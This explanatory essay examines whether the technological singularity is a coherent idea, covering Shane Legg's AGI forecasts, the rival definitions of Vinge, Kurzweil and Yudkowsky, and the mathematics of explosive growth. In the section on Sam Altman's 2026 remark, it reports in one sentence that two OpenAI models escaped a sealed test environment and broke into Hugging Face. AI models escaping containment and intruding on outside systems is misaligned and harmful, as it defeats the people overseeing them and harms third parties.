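# The Singularity: Whether the Concept Is Coherent, and Why Rapid Progress after Human-Level AI Is Hard to Date

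## What did Shane Legg doubt, and what did he expect?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes so fast that people can no longer foresee its course. Most accounts begin with a machine roughly as capable as a person. That machine helps build a better one, which helps build the next, and progress speeds up with each round.

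Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, has been forecasting human-level AI for more than twenty years. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Jonathan Despres asked him what he thought about the singularity and when it would happen. Legg replied that he did not know about a "singularity", but that he expected things to "get really crazy at some point after human level AGI", some time from 2025 to 2040.

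Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual current name for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people can do, though authors differ on how much of that work it must do and how well. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg among its fourteen authors, defines AGI as AI that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence in the report, AI has to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, a much higher standard than most people have in mind.

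Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Many writers expect recursive self-improvement to drive it, with AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea stayed theoretical for over half a century, but by 2026 at least one company had made recursive self-improvement its whole business.

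Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut that need by a factor of about 3 each year. They also estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, and that yearly investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5. Together these gains give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", though they warn that each factor is uncertain. Legg has based his forecasts on this general kind of growth from the start.

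### A word, an order of events and a range of dates

The interview with Despres is undated, but Legg was probably speaking in 2008 or 2009, and in 2010 at the latest. He refers to his doctoral thesis, which he finished in 2008. He expects machine learning to become noticeable in the mainstream around the middle of "the next decade" and then a boom in AI around 2020, so the next decade must be the 2010s. He also says he might end up working in finance, and he never mentions DeepMind, which he founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. Few people in the field would have agreed with him at the time. In a 2022 episode of the company's podcast, *DeepMind*, he recalled that ten or twelve years earlier the whole notion of AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that researchers would roll their eyes and walk away.

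Legg's answer contains a doubt about a word, a claim about the order of events and a range of dates. Any one of these could be right even if the others are wrong.

Legg's doubt is the hardest to interpret because he did not explain it. The quotation marks suggest that he distrusted the term. But "I don't know" may have been offhand, and it was also his entire answer to a question about the slow progress of cryonics. In a footnote to *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues observe that only hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, produces an actual singularity, and that people commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid takeoff. Legg was one of fourteen people who signed that report, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about seventeen years earlier. But the footnote's distinction would let someone coherently doubt the word and still expect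 the upheaval.

Legg does accept something close to one popular meaning of "singularity". He told TIME in 2023 that he did not know what life would look like if humanity survived the development of superintelligence, because it is hard "with just human intelligence to know what's going to happen".

Legg expected the craziness to follow human-level AI, but he did not say how soon, or that human-level AI alone would cause it. He could be wrong about the order, because things might get crazy first. AI systems improve unevenly, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives, which means that some superhuman abilities will precede it. They also doubt that AGI's entry into society will be a single transformative step, and suggest that a series of transformative changes may be a more apt description. If so, human-level AI is one point in a long sequence,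 and "after human-level AI" does little to identify where the upheaval begins.

Legg told Despres that the world would pass human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened", and that the crazy period could start as early as 2025 or as late as 2040. These dates allow a delay of zero to about fifteen years between human-level AI and the crazy period. That range includes both a sudden takeoff and a fairly slow one, so Legg's forecast is no help in choosing between them.

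Legg was more specific about the near term. He compared the AI of his day to the internet of 1988 and expected a boom around 2020 to open a decade of rapid progress, possibly after a market correction. The boom came, though most people would date it from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

### The forecasts of 2011

In 2011 Legg answered written questions about the risks of AI. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

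Legg was also asked how likely a human-level AI was to turn itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, within days or within five years. He gave no probabilities and objected that "human level" is vague, since a machine will be better than people at some things and worse at others. He thought a team of humans who understood the system would more likely scale it up to something significantly superhuman first, and that the machine would probably improve itself only after that. He did not predict how fast this self-improvement would go. He said it "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even theoretically optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns in intelligence from extra compute.

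Legg's view is much more cautious than the story in which a machine rewrites itself overnight. He expected people to direct the first advances beyond human level, and he thought progress might stall completely. His view also fits the fifteen-year window he gave Despres, since he had little reason to name a narrow range if he thought self-improvement could be anything from explosive to impossible.

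On the last day of the same year, he stated his forecast for human-level AGI in a different form on his blog. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later read him the forecast, which was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve when waiting time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, it starts at zero and has a long tail to the right, which makes the mean later than the mode, the most likely date.

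The two forecasts have similar central estimates but different spreads. Legg did not publish this comparison. The arithmetic is a reconstruction that assumes both forecasts count years from 2011.

In a log-normal distribution, the ratio of the mean to the mode determines the width, σ, through ln(mean/mode) = 1.5σ². Counting from 2011, a mean of 2028 is a wait of 17 years and a mode of 2025 is a wait of 14, so σ² = ln(17/14)/1.5 = 0.129 and σ = 0.36. The median wait is 17/e^(0.129/2), or 15.9 years. The 10% and 90% points are 15.9 × e^(±1.28 × 0.36), or about 10 and 25 years.

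The percentiles he gave earlier in the year correspond to waits of 7, 17 and 39 years. A log-normal also fits these quite well, but its σ is nearly twice as large, at ln(39/7)/(2 × 1.28) = 0.67.

| | Percentiles given in 2011 | Log-normal with mean 2028, mode 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance by | 2018 | 2021 |
| 50% chance by | 2028 | 2027 |
| 90% chance by | 2050 | 2036 |
| Years from 10% to 90% | 32 | 15 |
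| Width (σ) | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Starting the log-normal in 2001 instead moves its 10% and 90% dates to 2019 and 2038, which is still a far narrower range than 2018 to 2050. The practical difference is in the late tail, where the original log-normal leaves a 10% chance that human-level AI comes after 2036 and the percentiles leave about 28%. I think the percentiles are the better guide to his uncertainty, because he was answering a direct question about the extremes, whereas few people can judge intuitively what a three-year gap between mean and mode implies.

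In the same blog post, Legg made a shorter-term prediction that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that handled images, video games and physical actions, is a fair candidate, but it came out in 2022.

Legg told Patel in October 2023 that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He took from the book the premises that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Abundant compute and data would give people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. Better algorithms would in turn make compute and data more valuable and attract further investment. From these trends, he judged that during the 2020s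 developers would be able to train a model on significantly more data than a human experiences in a lifetime, and he guessed that this would eventually make AGI possible.

The part of Legg's argument about inputs has held up well. By 2023, as he pointed out, developers were training models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He was guessing that such training would lead to AGI, and no trend in compute or data could establish that. His argument also covers only the arrival of human-level AI and doesn't estimate how fast progress would be afterwards.

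### From 2023 to late 2026

Legg told Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but would not be surprised if it took longer. He expected somebody to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports second-hand that in the same year he gave an 80% chance before 2037.

ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports him as saying in March 2024 that AGI might come soon in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, but that its practical deployment was "decades away". Costs would have to fall and robotics would have to mature, and companies will not adopt an unprofitable system, however impressive it is. Two decades from 2024 is 2044, which is outside the window of 2025 to 2040 he had given years before. The two statements are compatible if things can get crazy without broad deployment, for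 instance through a burst of scientific research inside a few laboratories. If things count as crazy only once factories and wages change, the 2024 remark points to a later date.

By December 2025 he had split AGI into two levels. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his "minimal AGI" is an AI agent that can do the ordinary mental work most people can do. "Full AGI" would match everything human minds can achieve, including feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, inside the old window. Under a test he proposed, a system must first pass a comprehensive suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams with access to every detail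 of the system must then search for weak points for months and find none.

His minimal AGI is close to what he called AGI when he spoke to Patel, a machine that does the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. So his 50% estimate seems to have applied to roughly the same threshold since at least 2023.

In September 2026 Legg said that he remained "comfortable" with the 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Repeating the same number each year is bolder than it sounds, because a forecaster who learns nothing else must lower the chance of an event by a fixed date as time passes without it. The 2011 percentiles, fitted as above, put 42.6% of the probability before 2026 and 50% before 2028. If human-level AI had not arrived by the start of 2026, the chance of its arriving before 2028 would have fallen to (50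 − 42.6)/(100 − 42.6), or 13%. The narrower log-normal gives 24%. Both figures are reconstructions, and Legg's 50% was well above them. Progress since 2011 may have made him more confident, or minimal AGI may be an easier target than the human-level machine intelligence of the 2011 question. Probably both are true to some degree.

Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The change came amid a run of scientific results that researchers had produced with AI, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof had passed several independent technical checks by 27 November, but mathematicians had yet to absorb it, and several of the other results were still unverified. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi collected other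 forecasts that had shortened that month and argued that many of the forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have acted on earlier.

An exchange between Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun bears on Legg's old prediction that people would not agree about human-level AI. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk announced on 22 November 2026 that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

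Two months earlier, Legg himself had said it was premature for executives at Nvidia and OpenAI to claim that AGI was here, according to CNA. So by his own current standard, the world had not passed human-level AI by September 2026, and human-level AI was at best late relative to the mid-2020s date he gave Despres. The public disagreement does not support that date, since people would be arguing in much the same way if the threshold were still some years off.

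## What do people mean by the singularity?

At about the time Legg answered Despres, Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and noted that some critics wanted to drop the term altogether. He thought most uses fell into three groups: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

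### Where the meanings come from

Accounts of the singularity usually start with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves extremely irregularly, but one remembered remark is too little to show whether von Neumann meant the phrase technically. In recounting the conversation, Ulam did not mention intelligent machines or a date.

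In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered four ways it might happen: people might build AI, large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Whichever came first, he expected progress to become far faster. He called the event a singularity because it was "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

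Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, and he set that meaning aside. For him, "the superhumanity" was the essence of the singularity, and without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. But later in the same essay he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway". These differ, since a greater-than-human mind might appear and then improve slowly or not at all. Sandberg rightly complains that even Vinge's essay uses the word in several senses.

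Ray Kurzweil sees the singularity as the result of a much longer trend, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns". In Sandberg's summary of this law, each stage of biological and technological evolution produces better tools for the next, so the pace of progress rises exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, and another then continues the growth. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil described the singularity as a period of very fast and deep change and dated it to about 2045.

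Good's "intelligence explosion" was at first a separate term from "singularity". Vinge quoted Good's argument as an early account of runaway progress, and people have used the two terms interchangeably ever since.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who favoured Good's version, disliked seeing the ideas "mashed up into Singularity paste". In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated them and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

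| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they will do, so the future after them is unpredictable |
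| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and AI surges to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecast for 2099 that simply extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. The forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it predicts what happens after smarter minds appear, and it contradicts the strong explosion claim because those minds would speed up the doubling.

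An example with invented dates shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2029 and that computing power doubles every 18 months. By 2099, computing power would double about 47 times (70/1.5), growing roughly a hundred-trillion-fold. If the AI cut the doubling time to a week, the same growth would take 47 weeks. A forecaster who relied on the old trend would predict that level of computing power almost seventy years too late.

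Kurzweil makes confident forecasts about a time for which Vinge thought our models would be useless. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) expected computers of the 2040s to be billions of times more powerful than a simulation of the human brain requires. In a passage from his book, reprinted in *celebrating* on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he says there will be "no distinction between human and machine". But Vinge also devoted the last part of his essay to speculating about minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows, so he cannot have held the strong claim without exceptions.

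Sandberg also lists less common meanings. Some writers mean a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity joining into a super-organism. Others mean a crisis in a system that has become too complex to stay stable. An older definition assumes that technology follows an S-shaped curve and places the singularity at its midpoint, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition comes with no argument for why the midpoint matters. The literal meaning is infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg thought few if any people found plausible.

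### Four test cases

Four imagined futures help distinguish the main meanings. In the first, technology improves by a steady 3% a year for centuries and no machine ever outthinks people. In the second, AI takes fifty years to go from human level to superintelligence. In the third, AI improves itself rapidly for a few months and then reaches a limit. In the fourth, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic unrelated to AI makes forecasts worthless. None of these writers said whether these exact cases count as a singularity, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

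| Imagined future | Accelerating change | Limit to prediction | Superhuman intelligence | Rapid self-improvement | Infinite growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady exponential growth | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence over fifty years | Only if change speeds up | Yes, by Vinge's reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Burst that levels off | Only if other growth takes over | Only if it passes human level | Only if it passes human level | Yes | No |
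| Catastrophe without AI | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Growth at a constant percentage rate accelerates only in the weak sense that the yearly gain keeps getting bigger. The computer scientist Ed Felten points out in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that nobody finds a bank account paying 1% interest remarkable, though it also grows exponentially.

The fifty-year climb has one of Vinge's two "essences", superhuman intelligence, but not the other, a runaway. Sandberg describes an even calmer version, in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate and passes a constant human level without any acceleration. People might still experience a jump, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. Suppose that humans score 100 on some scale, that machines start at 0 and gain 2 points a year, and that people can only judge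 machines between 90 and 110. The machines would take 45 years to reach that range, and then ten to go from seeming slightly dim to seeming brilliant.

A burst of progress that levels off would fit easily into Kurzweil's account, since he expects every individual method to reach its limits. It would satisfy Yudkowsky's strong claim only if it leveled off far above human level.

The definitions differ most on whether a catastrophe counts as a singularity. It does if the singularity is any limit to prediction. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) reports a broad definition of the singularity as an event or phase that radically changes human civilisation, with genetic engineering among its possible causes. A catastrophe might count under that definition too. Vinge would have disagreed, because he thought a war could prevent the singularity. In 1983 he wrote in the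 magazine *Omni* that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

No future gets a "yes" in every column, and none involves infinite growth. Two people can therefore agree completely about what will happen and still disagree about whether a singularity is coming.

### Does an exponential curve have a special point?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thought the accelerating-change meaning was incoherent. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he objects that an exponential curve looks the same from every point along it, so the steep part always seems to be just ahead. *The Singularity is Nonsense* contains the same objection.

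The proof takes one line. Let a quantity grow as y(t) = Ae^(kt), and look at it again s years later:

y(t + s) = Ae^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × y(t)

A later stretch of an exponential curve is an earlier stretch multiplied by the constant e^(ks), where k is the growth rate and s is the time between the two stretches. Changing the units on the vertical axis removes this constant and makes the two graphs identical, so the shape of the curve doesn't make any date more special than another.

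For example, a quantity that doubles every two years grows from 1 to 1,024 in twenty years. About half of that growth comes in the last two years, so the chart seems to end in a nearly vertical rise. In the next twenty years the quantity grows from 1,024 to 1,048,576, and a chart of that period has exactly the same shape. On a chart of all forty years, the first rise looks almost flat. Kelly observed that anyone who had drawn such a chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

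Kelly also relied on an extended version of one of Kurzweil's charts, in which both axes are logarithmic and time runs backwards from the present. Kurzweil correctly replied that nobody can validly extend a chart like that. But the rescaling proof doesn't need the chart, and Kurzweil accepted its main point, agreeing that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity "is not a discrete event".

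His defence was that equal steps on the curve can have very unequal effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, which had enormous effects even though the growth looked the same on a logarithmic chart.

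This rescues the idea, but the special point is now a threshold in the world, which we cannot locate from the curve alone. If society changes when y reaches some level H, the date is t = ln(H/A)/k, and we have to justify H on other grounds. Kurzweil's own estimates of the computing power needed to recreate the human brain ran from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that hundredfold range is 6.6 doublings, which moves the date by about ten years.

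Kelly's proof also applies only to exponential growth. If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, a person can tell roughly where they are on the curve from how fast things are growing. Felten thought virtually nothing in nature or society grows like that. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post, noting that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The doubling time therefore fell from about 69,000 years to about 70. Christiano expected limits to stop the rise eventually, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates increased very much first. I find his history more persuasive than Felten's generalisation, though it only shows that growth has accelerated in the past.

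### Can a limit to prediction mark a date?

Vinge's meaning doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, so Kelly's proof doesn't apply to it. The problem with Vinge's meaning is that how far ahead someone can predict depends on who is predicting and when.

Suppose people can foresee the broad outline of the next h years. In year t, their view ends at t + h. If h is always twenty, that limit moves a year later every year and nobody reaches it. For the limit to stay at one date, h has to shrink by a year every year. Vinge believed that h was shrinking in something like this way. He wrote that science-fiction writers could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now soon ended in the unknowable. His evidence was the experience of a small group of writers, but his claim is one that could be true or false.

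It is hard to see how one date could apply to everybody. Someone who had merged with a computer, one of Vinge's routes to the singularity, could presumably predict further ahead than someone who had not. A superintelligence might foresee its own next century quite well. The "point where our models must be discarded" therefore applies to unaided humans, and it may come earlier for some of them than for others.

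Some things about minds much cleverer than ours can still be predicted. Yudkowsky explains the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did. That is true of the moves, but a beginner could still safely predict that Deep Blue would beat them. Physics allows other predictions. Sandberg notes that nothing can travel faster than light, so the volume of space that any civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time. Exponential growth in physical resources therefore cannot continue for ever.

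Kurzweil took a similar view. He said his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which light cannot escape, and that seeing beyond the historical singularity was "difficult rather than impossible".

I think this reply works, but it makes the idea much vaguer. Prediction becomes harder gradually, and sooner for details than for outlines. What people most want to know, such as how a superintelligence would treat them, may become hard to predict early on. Legg's 2023 remark about life after superintelligence is a modest claim of this kind, which is coherent but doesn't include a date.

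### Explosions with and without infinity

More recent authors define their terms carefully but still use them differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

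Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "intelligence explosion" for rapidly escalating capabilities, whether or not they tend toward infinity, and reserves "singularity" for the infinite case. In Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, an intelligence explosion likewise requires only rapid and accelerating progress.

The two schemes give different names to one of Ord's examples, an AI whose growth rate rises with the logarithm of its capability. Its capability outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. For Ord this is explosive growth without a singularity, while by the definitions of Cunningham and colleagues it is a self-sustaining acceleration without an intelligence explosion.

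The wider usage seems closer to Good's, who wrote only that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". It is also more useful, because under the narrow definition perhaps nobody expects an intelligence explosion. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite.

### The dispute over whether it has begun

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The remark sounded more dramatic because OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

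Reporters gave the word different meanings. Fortune (2026) defined it as AI that surpasses humans. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) of ABC News defined it as AI that can improve itself. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported that Altman himself described AI as having advanced along an exponential curve, with no single moment that stood out as the tipping point.

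That is close to Kurzweil's meaning, and Kelly's proof applies to it. If AI has been on one exponential curve, the curve's shape gives no more reason to announce the singularity in 2026 than in 2016. By Altman's account, he and his colleagues discussed the idea at lunch in 2016, but not very seriously. To justify announcing it in 2026, he would need to name a threshold that AI has crossed since then, and "no tipping point" suggests he didn't have one in mind.

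Altman had made a similar claim in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In the same post, he forecast AI systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots that might do real-world tasks in 2027. Someone who can forecast the next two years in that much detail is not past an event horizon in Vinge's sense. Fortune (2025) added that Altman was not yet talking about fully automated self-improvement.

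Many of the replies were about his motives. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity* reported accusations that he was selling both hype and fear, while his supporters pointed to coding agents, record spending on compute and the pace of new models. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave OpenAI an 11% chance of announcing AGI by the end of the year, but a company can have commercial or legal reasons to make or avoid such an announcement. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dismissed such talk as speculation.

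In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter said that the term has a precise meaning, which they took from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. In their view, today's AI meets neither condition. Their definition is narrower than Vinge's essay, which also included networks, brain interfaces and biology as routes to superhuman intelligence.

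Riemer and Peter say that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater. If so, they cannot also say that AI has failed to exceed human intelligence. They would have to say that this half of the definition has no clear meaning.

Riemer and Peter are more convincing on self-improvement, although their first point is weak. They object that a model's internal settings are fixed after training and that it learns nothing while it runs. But Good's argument requires only that a machine can design a better machine, and a model with fixed settings could do that by writing the code for its successor. Their better point is that AI contributes to training data and software, but people still start and direct each round of improvement. Altman had not claimed otherwise in 2025, so much of this disagreement may be about wording.

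## Can progress reach infinity in a finite time?

Few people expect literally infinite progress, but the idea has a precise mathematical form, and many models of self-improving AI start from it:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly capability affects its own growth. Doubling A doubles the speed if p is 1, quadruples it if p is 2, and raises it by only about 41% if p is 1/2.

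When p is 0, A rises in a straight line. When p is 1/2, A grows with the square of time. Every value of p below 1 gives growth slower than exponential, though still without an upper limit, and p = 1 gives the ordinary exponential. Above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. To find it, put everything involving A on one side, A^(−p) dA = k dt, and add up both sides from the starting level A₀ at time 0:

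1/A^(p−1) = 1/A₀^(p−1) − (p − 1)kt

The right-hand side falls steadily as time passes. When it hits zero, the left-hand side must be zero too, which requires an infinite A. That happens at

t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

The initial growth rate is kA₀^(p−1), so the time to infinity is 1/[(p − 1) × initial growth rate]. In this invented example, A starts at 1 and initially grows 50% a year.

| p | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years | After 19 years | Infinite at |
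| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.18 | 12 | 33 | Never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 148 | 13,360 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 1,024 | 10 trillion | Year 20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 20 | – | – | Year 2 |

The curves for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by just over 1% after a year and by a factor of nearly a billion after 19 years. This happens because with p = 1.1 each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, and times that keep shrinking by a fixed percentage add up to a finite total. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

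The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out several versions of this for AI in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In the simplest, each new piece of knowledge multiplies the power of computers. People working at a steady pace then produce exponential growth in computing power, but if computers produce the knowledge themselves, their power reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If both the power of each computer and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge and again reaches infinity in a finite time.

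Two effects that are unremarkable on their own can therefore multiply to produce explosive growth. Whether the feedback in AI research is that strong depends on the returns to research, which have to be measured rather than derived from the algebra.

### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

Nothing requires the feedback to be a power of A. Ord replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb to infinity takes

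t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Capability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when this integral is finite. For f(A) = A^p that means p above 1, as before.

In Ord's example, an AI's growth rate rises with the logarithm of its capability, so f(A) = A log A. Its capability outgrows every exponential because log A eventually exceeds any fixed rate. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so A does not become infinite in a finite time.

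If the feedback is A log A, then after n doublings from 1, log A is proportional to n, so the next doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The doublings keep getting shorter, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite total. If the feedback is A(log A)² instead, the times shrink like 1/n², and their total is finite.

The solution to Ord's equation is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), an exponential inside an exponential. Starting from 2, A passes a million after 3 units of time and 10^44 after 5, but it is still finite. If f(A) were A² instead, A would reach infinity after half a unit from the same start.

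Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found nearly the same example 23 years earlier. He was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity, then found that any exponent above 1 would produce one. Adding a logarithm instead gave a double exponential without a singularity, and squaring the logarithm produced a singularity again.

Kurzweil preferred the A log A form. In *SingularityisNear Appendix*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, he attributes the logarithm to a network effect. Sandberg recounts that Kurzweil thought the value of a network to each user might rise with the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes its total value proportional to n log n. That argument is reasonable, but Kurzweil also writes that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. This second argument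 is weaker, because a quantity that passes 10^44 almost at once will also exhaust a finite world. Finite resources rule out every curve that rises for ever, including the plain exponential, so they can't favour one over another.

It seems almost impossible for real feedback to fall between the exponential and the infinite cases when its strength is expressed as a power p, since p = 1 gives exponential growth and p = 1.001 already leads to infinity. Ord gives an example where intermediate growth would arise naturally, in which each member of a population of AI researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the population's size. But he concedes that slightly diminishing returns would push growth back below the exponential. If feedback were truly continuous, intermediate growth would be a curiosity.

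### The population equation of 1960

People have already fitted an equation with p above 1 to real data and used it to name a date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. Their best fit was

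N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. This corresponds to a growth exponent of about 2.01, and N becomes infinite at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* describes the equation as an extremely accurate account of population from year 1 to 1958. Von Foerster was not expecting an infinite crowd, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained at the time. He wanted attention for the problem of population growth.

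Population figures since 1960 show how accurate the equation has been. Its value for 2020 is 179 billion divided by 6.74, which is the 6.87 years remaining raised to the power 0.99. The result is 26.6 billion. Values for other years are calculated the same way, and the equation's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining.

| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population | Yearly growth rate from the equation |
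| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | About 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | About 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | Just under 8 billion | 14% |
| Mid-2026 | About 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 268% |

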